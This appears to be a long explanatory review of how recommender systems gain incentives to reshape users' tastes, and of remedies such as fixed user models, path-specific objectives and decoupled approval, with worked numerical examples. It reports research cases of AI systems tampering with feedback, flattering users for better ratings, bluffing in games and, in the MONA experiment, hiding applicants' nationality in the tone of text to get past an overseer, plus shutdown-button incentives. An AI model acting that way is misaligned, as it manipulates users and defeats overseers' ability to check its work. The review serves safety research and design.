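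Such signals correct some of the faults of clicks. A reader can click on a misleading headline and then report being dissatisfied. But the person who answers the survey is the person the feed has already influenced, so the path through the user remains:

posts → user state → reported satisfaction → reward

Suppose that in the two-state example a user is satisfied with 60% of calm items and 10% of outrage items while in N, but with 70% of outrage items while in S. Ten calm items produce 6.0 satisfied answers on average, and ten outrage items produce 0.1 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.4, so the system still does better by moving the user to S. If users in S were satisfied with only 40% of outrage items, the outrage feed would produce 3.7, fewer than the calm feed. Surveys can therefore remove the incentive to create habits that people dislike while they have them, but not the incentive to create tastes that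 people approve of once they have acquired them.

Kuaishou's test can't distinguish these cases either. Users may have given more satisfied answers because the videos were better or because the users had become easier to satisfy, though seven days is little time for users to change in that way.

### Scoring items by the user's original tastes

Everitt and colleagues propose a reward that doesn't depend on the user's reaction at all. It takes three steps:

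1. Learn a model of the user's preferences as they were before the recommender influenced them.
2. Hold that model fixed.
3. Each time the recommender shows an item, reward it with the engagement that the model predicts for that item, whatever the user actually does.

Write M₀(a) for the predicted probability that the original user would click on item a. Under the new design the reward at step t is

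rₜ = M₀(aₜ)

and the value of a policy is the discounted sum of these predictions, E[M₀(a₀) + γM₀(a₁) + γ²M₀(a₂) + …].

This design removes the arrow from the user's influenced opinions to the reward in the causal influence diagram. Posts still change opinions, and opinions still affect real clicks, but the reward depends only on the posts and on the model of the user's original opinions, which no post can alter. The system still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it selects posts that the user would have liked given their original opinions.

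In the two-state example, a calm item now scores 0.5 and an outrage item 0.2 at every step, whichever state the user is in. Ten calm items score 5.0 in total and ten outrage items 2.0. Outrage items after the first now also score 0.3 less than calm ones, so the calm feed scores higher at any horizon and any discount factor. The formal test also finds no instrumental control incentive. If the user were in S despite a calm feed, real clicks would fall from 5.0 to 3.0 but the reward would stay at 5.0, so the system cannot change its reward by changing the user's state.

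The design also removes the incentive to cause changes that most people would welcome. In the earlier example, a model of the original user scores every cat post at 0.5 and every panda post at 0.4, so the feed always shows cats and the user never discovers pandas. Because an item's score doesn't depend on what came before it, planning ahead brings no benefit, and a designer who wanted a long horizon for good reasons would lose the benefits of one.

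### The one remedy that carries over

Kasirzadeh and Evans considered this design as one of several remedies for reward tampering. The others fail for recommenders because they assume uninformativity, which is violated when a user's clicks reveal their hidden interests.

Two of the failed remedies, direct learning and counterfactual agents, concern how a system learns its intended reward. The third concerns how a system responds to the prospect that its reward function will change. Its later actions would then serve a different goal from its present ones, which researchers call time inconsistency. A *time-inconsistency-considering* agent accounts for this prospect when it plans. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that under three assumptions, one of them uninformativity, the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for its reward function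 is to preserve it. Even that goal can cause problems, as in an example where the agent avoids its user, who could change its reward function, and keeps gathering rocks.

The remaining remedy is the *time-inconsistency-ignoring* agent, which scores every future step with its present reward function, as if that function could never change. It therefore gains nothing by altering or protecting the function. Kasirzadeh and Evans equate the recommender version of this agent with the proposal by Everitt and colleagues. The user's clicks can still reveal their interests, since that information does not affect the reward.

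They don't think this would be easy to implement, because a designer would need a sufficiently detailed model of the user's preferences and a way to let the modelled preferences evolve naturally without tying the model to the user's actual behaviour.

### Why a click predictor is not a fixed user model

Everitt and colleagues specify that the model must predict whether the *original* user would click, without including the effects of posts that the user has read since. A platform that ranks items by predicted clicks does not meet this requirement if its model is trained on ordinary data, which include those effects.

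Suppose a platform shows ten items to each of many users who start in N, choosing calm or outrage at random each time. Half the users are in S by the second item and three-quarters by the third. Over the whole log, users are in N for only about 20% of the items. The average click rate on outrage items is therefore

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68

and the rate on calm items is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34. A model that learns these averages prefers outrage by two to one. Freezing it doesn't help, because a system rewarded by this model would show outrage to every new user from the first item. If the platform trained only on the first item that each user saw, the model would learn the right values, 0.5 for calm and 0.2 for outrage.

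Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest predicting how many clicks each post would get if the platform offered it individually. In the earlier version of the work, Carey and colleagues suggest either showing one post to each user or using a model that assumes independence between posts. Assuming independence would not be enough here, because the model that learned 0.68 from the mixed log also ignores what came before each item. Showing one post per user avoids the problem, but it reveals little about any individual. To learn one person's tastes, the platform has to show that person several items, which may change those tastes.

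Carey and colleagues warn that removing the incentive to influence one variable does little in practice if a correlated variable (a proxy) still affects the reward. The model trained on the mixed log is an example, because its predictions are highest for items that do well with users who have already changed.

Retraining causes a further problem. Kuaishou's ranker updates continuously on new clicks and survey answers, and Li and colleagues reject a frozen reference model because it "quickly becomes outdated" as interests evolve. (Their reference model serves to steady the training and does not represent anyone's original tastes, but a frozen user model would age in the same way.) If the feed has moved a user to S, a refitted model scores outrage at 0.8 and calm at 0.3. The path through the user is open again, with one extra step:

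posts → user state → logged clicks → refitted model → later reward

A learner that treats the current model as permanent has no incentive to change the user, but a learner selected on its results across several refits can gain by changing the user before a refit. Suppose the platform refits the model to the user once, after the fifth of ten items. A feed of only calm items earns 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 predicted clicks. If one of the first five items is outrage instead, the first half earns 0.2 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.2, because the old model still scores calm items at 0.5 even though the user now clicks on fewer of them. After the refit, five outrage items earn 5 × 0.8 = 4.0, which brings the total to 6.2.

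Training that uses only the present model includes only the loss of 0.3, so the recommender learns to show calm items. But if engineers run several versions and keep the one with the highest total over all ten items, a version that happened to show one outrage item early on will win. Krueger and colleagues found that this kind of outer selection could reveal a hidden incentive. If the engineers compare versions by real clicks or return visits, the comparison itself rewards observed engagement, even if they never refit the model.

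### When the model is out of date or wrong

A designer can close the path by never refitting the model, but then nothing corrects the model's errors. The table shows four cases of the two-state example, each covering ten items. "Predicted reward" is the reward the system receives under the fixed model, and "real clicks" is the average number of clicks the user makes.

| Case | Feed with the highest predicted reward | Predicted reward | Real clicks |
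|---|---|---|---|
| User changes only if shown outrage | Calm | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| User also drifts to S unprompted | Calm | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Clickbait is available | Clickbait | 7.0 | 3.4 |
| Model scores outrage at 0.55 by mistake | Outrage | 5.5 | 7.4 |

In the second case, a user in N has a 10% chance at each step of moving to S for reasons unrelated to the feed. By the tenth item the user is more likely than not to be in S, and by the fiftieth almost certain to be. The system keeps offering calm items, which a user in S clicks 30% of the time, although the same user would click outrage items 80% of the time. A feed that adapted to the user's state without influencing it would get about 6.0 clicks over the first ten items instead of 4.3. The fixed model's reward stays at 0.5 per item, so the system's score doesn't reflect the lost clicks.

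Whether losing those clicks is bad depends on what S is. If S is a state of agitation, the user may be better off with calm items. But Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a user who becomes interested in politics of their own accord and starts clicking on the occasional political article. A system with an outdated model would still rarely recommend politics, which Kasirzadeh and Evans call a poor service.

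The clickbait case, which uses the same click rates as before, is worse because the system causes the damage. A model of the original user doesn't account for the lost trust, so the system still gets a reward of 0.7 for every clickbait item, while real clicks fall to 0.3 per item after the first. Carroll and colleagues find the same in their clickbait example, where a system that serves the user's initial preferences chooses clickbait at every step. A system rewarded for real clicks over a long enough horizon would have avoided it. The fixed model removes the system's incentive to change the user, but it also removes any incentive to avoid changes that both the user and the platform would regret.

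The last row concerns errors in the model. Because the policy picks the items that score highest, it tends to pick ones the model overrates. If the model scores outrage at 0.55 when a user in N would click only 20% of the time, the feed fills with outrage and moves the user to S, where the user clicks 80% of the time. An engineer comparing the model with real clicks would find 7.4 clicks where the model had predicted 5.5, and might conclude that the model had underrated outrage.

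Even small random errors in the model matter when there are many kinds of item. Suppose the platform also has 100 other kinds of item, each of which a user in N would click on 40% of the time. If the model's estimates of these rates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest estimate will be about 0.525 on average, which is above the 0.5 for calm items. The system would then show that kind of item at every step and get 4.0 clicks from ten items instead of 5.0. With an ordinary click reward, the missing clicks would soon bring the estimate down, but a fixed model is deliberately not updated.

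### Locking in the original preferences

A fixed model may also preserve preferences that are not worth preserving. Someone who has used a platform for years has no preferences left that the platform hasn't influenced. If the platform fits the model while the user is in S, the model scores outrage at 0.8, and the feed shows outrage from then on. If the user later returns to N, the next outrage item moves them back to S.

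Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They study a general objective that adds up rewards over time, scoring every step by the person's initial preferences. In one example, an AI system can expose a man to conspiracy theories. He would never want to see them beforehand, but once he believes them he always wants more. If the system learns his preferences before he has seen any, it won't show him any, but if it learns them afterwards, it keeps exposing him and draws him back in if he loses interest. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because he will ask for more as long as he believes the theories.

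Lock-in can also mean actively preventing a change in preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a robot helps a human player who at first enjoys only delivering finished plates. If the player handled onions, they would come to enjoy that too. A robot that serves the player's initial preferences has reason to stop them from putting an onion in a pot, even when adding the onion would raise the score, because a player who enjoys handling onions would deliver fewer plates.

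Serving someone's initial preferences can even require changing them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it. Judged by his initial preferences, the best policy is still to push him into poetry and keep him there, although he then rates his situation at −10 at every step. Carroll and colleagues point out that one can construct such examples with arbitrarily large later dissatisfaction.

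A feed rewarded with M₀(a) for each item avoids Derek's problem because its reward depends only on the items it shows. Derek's assistant is rewarded according to how he lives, which it can affect by influencing him. A recommender would have the same problem if its designers used the user's initial preferences to judge what later happened to the user, for example by rewarding a careers site when people entered the profession they initially wanted.

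Carroll and colleagues also consider a system that makes a new plan at every step, using the person's current preferences and ignoring that these may change. They describe it as essentially identical to the time-inconsistency-ignoring agent. It would still talk Derek into becoming a poet, but it would stop encouraging him once he disliked the life. In the two-state example, it would show calm items to a user in N and switch to outrage if the user drifted to S. This solves the staleness problem without rewarding the system for moving anyone. But it would also keep showing outrage to a user whom the feed had moved to S by accident. To treat the two users differently, a designer needs a baseline, an estimate of how each user's state would have developed if the system had not acted on it.

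## Rewarding only the effects that bypass the user's preferences

A fixed user model doesn't account for changes in the user that are unrelated to the feed. Farquhar and colleagues propose a more flexible design called a path-specific objective. The designer estimates how the user's preferences would have developed without the system's influence, then rewards the system as if they had developed that way, even if its recommendations changed them.

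### Delicate states

The designer first divides the state of the world into a robust part, which the system may influence freely, and a delicate part, which it should have no incentive to influence. Farquhar and colleagues call a state delicate if it is both subtle, meaning it is hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning deliberate action can easily harm it. They suggest a person's political beliefs as an example.

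A state can be subtle because there is no ethical way to rank its possible values, or because the designers don't trust themselves to write the ranking down. Sometimes the law forbids the reward. For example, a system rewarded for moving the market price of an asset could be committing market manipulation. In other cases, designers can write a suitable reward but cannot enforce it. If the delicate state includes the program that computes the reward, a system that alters the program may escape the penalty for doing so.

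Designers cannot solve the problem just by leaving the delicate state out of the reward. A click reward does not include users' political views, yet it can still give the system an incentive to change them.

Removing the incentive is enough only if the state is also stable, which means that actions aimed at something else are unlikely to harm it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily if someone presses the right spots but survives random fumbling or even use as a mallet. They also give an example from computer security. Making people type "Delete my repo" before they delete their work prevents accidents but does not stop an attacker, whereas a secret password does both. Path-specific objectives suit states that are protected only against accidents.

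They hypothesize that political beliefs are stable, reasoning that most people can think critically and are influenced from many directions. In the 2023 experiment on X, switching on the algorithmic feed shifted several political views, which gives some reason to doubt this hypothesis.

### Building the objective

The system chooses an action in four steps:

1. The designer picks a default action, such as showing a calm item.
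2. A model works out how the delicate state would develop after the default action.
3. For each action the system could take, the model computes the total reward, with the delicate state following the course from step 2 and everything else responding to the action.
4. The system takes the action with the highest total.

Write a for an action, ā for the default, Z(a) for the course of the delicate state after a, and U(a, Z) for the total reward when the system takes a and the delicate state follows Z. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises

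E[U(a, Z(a))]

and a path-specific objective maximises

E[U(a, Z(ā))]

Strictly, the path-specific effect of a is U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā, Z(ā)), but the second term is the same for every a, so it doesn't affect the choice. Because a feed makes many decisions, the calculation also needs an assumption about the later ones. Farquhar and colleagues assume that these decisions follow the policy the system currently predicts it will use.

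In the two-state example, suppose the default is a calm feed and users never drift. Then Z(ā) is N at every step, so ten outrage items score 2.0 and ten calm items score 5.0. The score of 2.0 is the U′ from the test for a control incentive. Under a path-specific objective, the system trains on the reward from this imagined case.

In the causal diagram, the objective amounts to cutting the arrows into the delicate state from the system's actions and from the robust state. The designer has to cut both sets because a feed can change tastes indirectly, for example by leading someone to follow new accounts that influence them later. Without these arrows, no directed path runs from the action through the delicate state to the reward, so Everitt and colleagues' theorem rules out a control incentive. The model computes Z(ā) without using a, so no choice of a can improve it.

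The arrows out of the delicate state remain, so tastes still affect clicks, and the system still gains by matching its items to the tastes it expects users to have. Unlike a penalty on change, this design also gives the system no reason to keep those tastes constant.

### Three ways to set the baseline

The substituted course, Z(ā), is the baseline, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate it. They consider a policy baseline the most principled. The designer picks a trustworthy default policy and simulates how the delicate state would develop under it, which requires a good simulation of the whole system. A designer who lacks one but knows roughly how the state tends to change can use a state baseline, which applies a rule for that change directly. The simplest option is a fixed state, which assumes that the delicate state doesn't change. The fixed user model is an example.

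Whichever method the designer uses, the estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on the action it helps to score, or the system can again earn reward by influencing the user. If the designer instead uses the state's actual course under the system's own policy, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning.

The choice matters once users drift. Suppose again that a user in N has a 10% chance at each step of moving to S for reasons unrelated to the feed, and that the system plans all ten items at the start. After n steps without outrage, the chance that the user is still in N is q = 0.9ⁿ. The next item then scores

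- 0.5q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.2q if it is calm
- 0.2q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.6q if it is outrage

An outrage item scores higher than a calm one when q is below 0.625. After four steps q is 0.66, and after five it is 0.59, so the best plan is five calm items followed by five outrage items. The sixth item moves the remaining 59% of users to S. The system gets no reward for moving them, since the baseline continues as if they had seen only calm items, but nothing penalizes it for doing so. With only calm items, 35% of users would still have been in N after ten steps.

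| Baseline | Best plan | Score | Real clicks | Users moved to S by the feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed state N | 10 calm | 5.0 | 4.3 | 0% |
| 10% drift (state baseline, or policy baseline with a calm default) | 5 calm, 5 outrage | 4.9 | 6.0 | 59% |
| Policy baseline with a random default | 1 calm, 9 outrage | 7.2 | 7.2 | 90% |

The last row shows how much the result depends on the default policy. A feed that picks calm or outrage items at random moves half of its users to S with the first item. If that feed is the default, the system treats this influence as something that would have happened anyway and shows outrage from the second item on. It therefore changes nearly everyone even though it has no control incentive. Errors in a state baseline have similar effects. If the designer overestimates the drift as 20% a step, the system switches to outrage at the fourth item, when 73% of users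 are still in N.

Companies may already have some data on a suitable default. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (2026) uses holdback data, which record what people do when they do not receive a recommendation, to avoid wasting recommendations on content that users would have streamed anyway. It notes that recommendation models rarely use such data. The same data could help estimate how users behave without a given system. But they record behaviour rather than tastes, and they could serve as a baseline for slow changes only if they covered people who had gone without the recommendations for a long time.

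A system that could observe the user's state before each item would get about as many clicks as the mixed plan without shifting anyone's state, because it could show outrage only to users who had already drifted to S. But a feed observes only clicks and has to infer the state from them.

### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with a small game in which an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route takes so much time that the agent earns a reward of only 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but clears the path. The person's position is the delicate state.

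An ordinary agent barges the person off the short path and then takes it, for a return of 10. An agent with a path-specific objective and a fixed state scores every plan as if the person were still blocking the short path. Barging doesn't clear the path under this scoring, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1. The designer intends this lower return because the reward leaves out something the designer cares about.

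The agent's behaviour becomes more interesting when it sometimes makes mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues gave it a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so that it occasionally barged by accident. When that happened, it took the short path, since the person was already in the river. Its average return rose to 1.43. They also scored the agents with a corrected return that takes off 11 for barging. The ordinary agent got −1, the path-specific agent got 1, and the error-prone version got 0.9. (In this game a designer could simply have used the penalty as the reward. The method is meant for cases where nobody knows how to write one.)

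The agent adapts to the accident because its baseline restarts from the present at each decision. This is sensible in the ice cream example, because going the long way would not get anyone out of the river. It is less clearly right when a feed has accidentally moved a user to S. If people tended to return to N when left alone, showing them more outrage would keep them from recovering. To treat a user moved by accident differently from one who drifted to S, a designer has to start the baseline before the accident, but then the system, like a fixed model, scores items by preferences the user no longer has.

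### The news site again

In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, selecting the most accurate learners made users' interests change faster. Farquhar and colleagues re-ran the simulation with path-specific objectives. They treated users' interests as delicate and users' loyalty (how likely each type of user was to be active) as robust, assuming that a site may build loyalty through good service but should not try to change what people like.

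The objective changed only the score used for selecting learners. The score replaced users' actual interests with one of three baselines: the interests they started with, the interests they would have had after random recommendations, or the interests produced by a rule that made each user's favourite topic slightly more appealing at every step. Each method ran 100 times for 2,000 steps.

All three baselines reduced the drift in users' interests compared with ordinary selection, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy was comparable, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping, the remedy Krueger and colleagues had tried, looked better at first because it slowed learning, but its learners later became more accurate than the others and caused more drift.

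None of the methods eliminated the drift. Even random recommendations changed users' interests, because the simulation makes users more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows the same topics repeatedly, so it changes users' interests faster, with or without an incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this environment is not stable and that removing the incentive does not make it safe. The comparison still helps separate two causes of drift that are hard to tell apart on a real platform. The drift that disappeared under the path-specific score came from selection for influence, and the rest was a side effect of recommending things people like.

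### Earlier proposals with the same structure

Researchers had already suggested several remedies that replace what would happen in part of the world with a default course of events. In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), Jessica Taylor formalised an idea that Taylor credits to Chris Olah. An AI system chooses among its actions as if they could not affect a certain variable, whose assumed distribution is the one that the system's own behaviour produces.

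Taylor's example is a system with a shutdown button. It can shut down at once, press the button and then shut down, make ten paperclips (after which someone presses the button), or destroy the button and make nine. If nobody presses the button, it earns one point per paperclip. If the button is pressed, it earns 10 points for shutting down at once, 5 for pressing the button itself and nothing for the other two actions. No single action is consistent with this rule. If the system makes ten paperclips, someone presses the button, so shutting down would have scored higher. But nobody presses the button if it shuts down, and then making paperclips would have scored higher. The only solution is to do each half the time. The button is then pressed half the time, and both actions are worth 5 points on average. Destroying the button is worth only 4.5, because the system gets no credit for preventing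 the press.

Taylor's rule does not need a trustworthy default policy, and it still gives a good result in the two-state example. Suppose users do not drift and the system starts by showing only outrage. The user is in N when the first item appears, so, taking the resulting user states as given, the system should have shown a calm item first. Once it does, the user is still in N for the second item, so that item should be calm too. Each round of correction moves the first outrage item back by one position, and after ten rounds the whole feed is calm.

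*Human Control* (2023) describes causal indifference, a related design for shutdown, as a special case of a path-specific objective. The system prepares for a possible shutdown instruction but ignores its own influence on whether the instruction comes.

Decoupled approval is a training method for systems that can corrupt the feedback they learn from. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) begins with the example of a personal assistant that is trained on its user's satisfaction and may learn to make the user easier to satisfy. Under decoupled approval, the system draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one, and asks the user to rate the other.

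Suppose the assistant can help or flatter. The user's honest rating is 0.7 for help and 0.4 for flattery, but flattery also creates a good mood that adds 0.5 to whatever the user rates next. If the user rates what the assistant has just done, flattery gets 0.9 and help gets only 0.7. With decoupled approval, the user instead rates a separately drawn action. Let p be the chance that the assistant has just flattered. Help then gets 0.7 + 0.5p on average and flattery gets 0.4 + 0.5p, so help stays ahead by 0.3 whatever p is. Uesato and colleagues prove that decoupled approval works when the corruption adds the same amount to every rating, as it does here. In a simulated 3D environment, ordinary learners tampered with their feedback, while learners with decoupled approval avoided tampering and still did the task well.

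Recommenders are a harder case, because a feed that changes tastes doesn't raise all ratings equally. Suppose a user starts in N, sees one item and then reacts to a second, drawn separately. If the first item was outrage with probability p, the user clicks on a second outrage item with probability 0.2 + 0.6p and on a calm one with probability 0.5 − 0.2p. The user is therefore more likely to click on outrage when p exceeds 0.375. A system that starts by choosing at random would then learn to show more outrage, even with decoupled feedback. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption leaves out many realistic forms of corruption.

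The third related idea concerns systems that learn what their reward is while they pursue it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call such a learning process uninfluenceable if facts about the environment alone determine the reward, so that the system can discover it but not change it. In their example, a system told to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour ago cannot influence that reward. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the system can write its own reward. If it refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody turned the system on, the system again cannot influence the reward.

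Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a grid where an agent can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. The agent learns which career is right by asking a parent, and each step reduces its reward by 0.1. In one version, both parents would say "doctor". The ordinary agent learned not to ask. Without an answer it remained uncertain, so going for the money had an expected value of 4.9, even though it earned −0.1 by the parents' standard. The counterfactual agent used the answer the mother would have given, fetched the stethoscope and earned 0.9. A recommender built on the same principle would try to satisfy the preferences a user would have had under a default feed. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that designers have to settle a great deal in advance, because if people can modify the learning process while the system runs, the system can almost certainly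 influence it.

### What experiments cannot measure

A path-specific objective is the reward a recommender would receive in a situation that never occurs. Suppose a feed leads someone to follow new accounts. Following them changes which posts the person can later click on, and it also changes the person's tastes. The objective should count only the first effect. Measuring that effect alone would require someone who has followed the accounts but has the tastes of someone who has not, and an experimenter cannot produce such a person by assigning people to different feeds.

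Farquhar and colleagues cite a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl showing that experiments alone cannot identify a path-specific effect if some variable affected by the action leads to the outcome both by a path that the effect includes and by one that it excludes. When a feed makes several decisions, the robust state is usually such a variable. A researcher with a simulator can avoid the problem by running it twice with the same random draws and copying the user's tastes from one run into the other. Outside a simulator, the estimate depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm.

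Farquhar and colleagues reply that even their rough approximations remove the control incentive, because the action can't affect the substituted state in any of them. This is true, but a bad estimate can still cause harm without that incentive, as the random default did above.

For a single decision the effect is easier to measure. Shrivastava, Kawakami and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification for Causal Mediation Analysis*, give a method for finding the option with the highest path-specific value in as few trials as possible. The value of option x is

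θ(x) = Σ P(click | x, z) × P(z | x₀)

where z is the variable to be ignored, x₀ is the default option, and the sum runs over all values of z. The first factor comes from trials of x and the second from trials of the default.

They tested the method on records of about 3.2 million advertisement displays, comparing ten advertisements with the effect of position removed. The advertisement with the highest click rate was not the one with the highest path-specific value. It had appeared in the top slot 23.7% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the one with the highest path-specific value. The method correctly identified the latter in all 100 runs, using a median of about 13,000 trials.

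Position on a page is much easier to handle than a person's tastes, because the platform records it. The formula also assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both z and the clicks, an assumption that data cannot verify. For tastes this is doubtful, since an upsetting news event could make people both more sensitive to outrage and more likely to click on it. And the formula requires every value of z to occur with every option. In the two-state example, an outrage item always moves the user to S, so no trial can show how someone who has just seen outrage but stayed in N would react to the next item.

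### When two things change together

Armstrong and Gorman base an objection on gaps of this kind. They imagine an online game that matches a new player against a stronger opponent to sell weapons. The opponent carries either a longsword or an equally good but flashy, expensive mace. A player who loses to the mace comes to overrate it and buys one. To remove the incentive, the designer has the system predict what the player would have bought with their original ranking of the weapons.

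However, a player who watches the mace in use also learns how to fight with one, so the ranking and the skill always change together. The data therefore never include a player who has learned to use the mace but still ranks the two weapons equally, which is the player whose purchases the system has to predict. If the system has learned that purchases depend on the ranking, it will predict that this player buys a longsword, and the design works. If it has learned that they depend on skill, it will predict a mace and keep pushing maces. Both models fit the data perfectly. Real data will contain a few exceptions that could help tell the models apart, but these may be unrepresentative. If the exception is an artist who buys the mace for its looks, the system would base its treatment of all players on that artist.

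The same could happen in a feed. Suppose every user who develops a taste for outrage also follows angry accounts, and the designer treats tastes as delicate and follows as robust. A model could attribute the extra clicks to the follows. Holding tastes at N would then not change its predictions, and ten outrage items would score 7.4 again. The system would behave as if the diagram contained a path through tastes, although it contains none.

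Everitt and colleagues conceded that influence can still occur as a side effect. Armstrong replied that the danger was greater, because a system can learn to act as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. Farquhar and colleagues treat the objection as a problem of stability and call for research on systematic side effects, such as when the content that interests a user most is also the content that would radicalise them. But stability is only half of the objection. The mace problem comes from a wrong model and could arise even if the delicate state were stable, whereas an unstable environment can lead to bad side effects even when the system's model is perfect. More varied data would help with the mace problem. For example, a platform could ask some users to unfollow the angry accounts and see whether they still click on outrage.

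An experiment with language models shows that influence blocked through one variable can pass through a related one. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to process loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more favourably for some applicants than for others.

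Their remedy is to train each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of whether the step looks useful for later. This removes the incentive to set up future rewards, and the hidden signals did not develop. They then replaced the overseer's judgement with a forecast, made by passing the summary to a frozen copy of the model and checking its decision. The model again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the summary's tone could still affect the frozen copy's decision. A recommender's designers face the same risk if they hold the user's tastes at a baseline but let the forecast of clicks depend on something else that carries the same information.

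### Drawing the line

The designer has to decide which parts of the user to treat as delicate, and the decision changes what the system does. In the clickbait version of the two-state example, the first clickbait item makes the user lose trust in the feed and click less afterward. If the designer treats trust as delicate, the scoring assumes it stays intact, as it would under a calm default, and ten clickbait items score 7.0. If the designer treats trust as robust, they score 3.4, and the system has an incentive to avoid clickbait until the last item. A path-specific objective can therefore discourage damage to trust while ignoring changes in taste, which a fixed model of the whole user cannot do. But the designer must be able to tell a loss of trust from a change of taste. Farquhar and colleagues describe the choice of what to treat as delicate as a complicated ethical decision, and admit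 that it is often unclear how to divide reality into the variables of a diagram.

Cutting every path through the user also rules out influence that people want. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested path-specific objectives in two small games where one player can mislead another. In the first, a player who is usually strong but sometimes weak chooses to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees the choice decides whether to attack. Without a safeguard, the weak player learned to defend in order to look strong. When they cut the path through the opponent's decision, the player learned to act honestly because bluffing no longer helped it.

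In the second game, the first player sees a number and sends a message, and the second player bets on what the number is. The first player can earn a reward only through that bet. When the objective excluded this path, every message was worth the same, so the first player learned nothing, not even to report the number truthfully. A different safeguard, which checked each new policy for deception before accepting it, did produce honest reports. That method needs a definition of deception and a safe policy to start from, and it checked every possible situation, which would be impractical in a large system. Sahbane and colleagues point out that path-specific objectives prevent a system from learning to deceive, but also from learning to teach or persuade. A music service could still introduce listeners to unfamiliar genres, but it would not be rewarded for any tastes they developed as a result.

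Even after deciding which parts of the state are delicate, a designer has to estimate them from what the platform records. For a recommender, this means inferring a person's tastes from their clicks and then predicting how those tastes would have developed under a feed they never saw.

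## Learning a model of how users change

A fixed user model requires an estimate of a user's preferences at one moment. A path-specific objective also requires a forecast of how those preferences would develop under a default feed, or with no system at all. To check a new policy before release, designers need to know how it would change users. In the two-state example, the table of click probabilities and the rule about outrage items supply all of this information. A real platform has only a log of what it showed and what users clicked on under past policies. The log contains no data on undeployed policies and little evidence of how preferences develop without the system, because it records users only while they are on the platform.

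In their 2022 work on induced preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to learn these forecasts from logs.

### From choices to preferences

In their model, the hidden user state includes the user's preferences, u, a list of numbers. Each item, x, is a list of the same length, and its value to the user is x·u, the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. At each step the system shows a slate, s, a set of items. The user picks one item, and the hidden state then changes depending on the old state and the slate.

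Since the log never records preferences, the method needs a choice model, a formula that links preferences to the item a person picks. Carroll and colleagues use the conditional logit model:

P(x | s, u) = exp(β x·u) / Σ exp(β y·u)

where the sum runs over every item y in the slate, and β sets how consistently the user picks the best match. Suppose a slate has one item worth 1 to the user and one worth 0. With β at 1, the user picks the better item 73% of the time, and with β at 4, 98% of the time. With β at 0 the choice is random.

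The method assumes that this formula is known. Some algorithms can learn both how a hidden state changes and how behaviour depends on it, but the standard one assumes that the state changes linearly and that its size is known. Neither assumption is likely to hold for people. Assuming only the choice model is a weaker requirement than that of earlier simulations of preference shifts, which assumed the entire process by which users change.

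The rest comes from a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models. From the slates and choices so far, it produces a belief, b(u), which is a probability for each set of preferences the user might have at the next step. The choice model converts the belief into a prediction about the next choice:

P(x | s) = Σ P(x | s, u) × b(u)

where the sum runs over the possible preferences. Training adjusts the network until its predicted choices fit the logged ones, so it never needs a record of anyone's actual preferences.

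In the two-state example, a belief that gives N a 70% chance implies that the user clicks a calm item with probability 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.44. If N and S are equally likely at first, one click on a calm item raises the chance of N only to 62.5%, so the network has to combine evidence from many choices.

Different beliefs can also lead to the same prediction. A predicted click rate of 0.4 on calm items could come from a belief that the user is equally likely to be in N or S, or from certainty that the user is in a third state halfway between them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the correct belief may be impossible to identify from choices. This caused no problems in their experiments, which they attribute to restricting the network's beliefs to mixtures of a few bell-shaped curves. With real users, they could not have checked for such problems, because the users' true preferences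 would be unknown.

### Simulating a user under a new feed

To forecast how a new policy would change a user, the program repeats four steps:

1. The network takes the user's log and produces a belief about their next preferences.
2. The new policy picks a slate.
3. The choice model gives the probability of each choice, and the program draws one at random.
4. The program adds the slate and the simulated choice to the log.

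Averaging over many runs gives a forecast for any future step. As a run continues, simulated choices under the new policy make up more of the log, so the network has to predict from histories that may differ from its training data. Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs, which usually come from many different policies, will be varied enough for the network to handle these histories.

The procedure starts from the user as they are now. If the platform has already changed the user, a designer may want to know how the user would have developed if another policy had been used from the start. A second network estimates the user's initial preferences from their later choices, and a third simulates forward from that estimate. A feed that picks items at random serves as a proxy for having no recommender. The second network recovers only the initial preferences, not other parts of the initial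 state, such as what the user expected from the feed.

### Testing it where the answer is known

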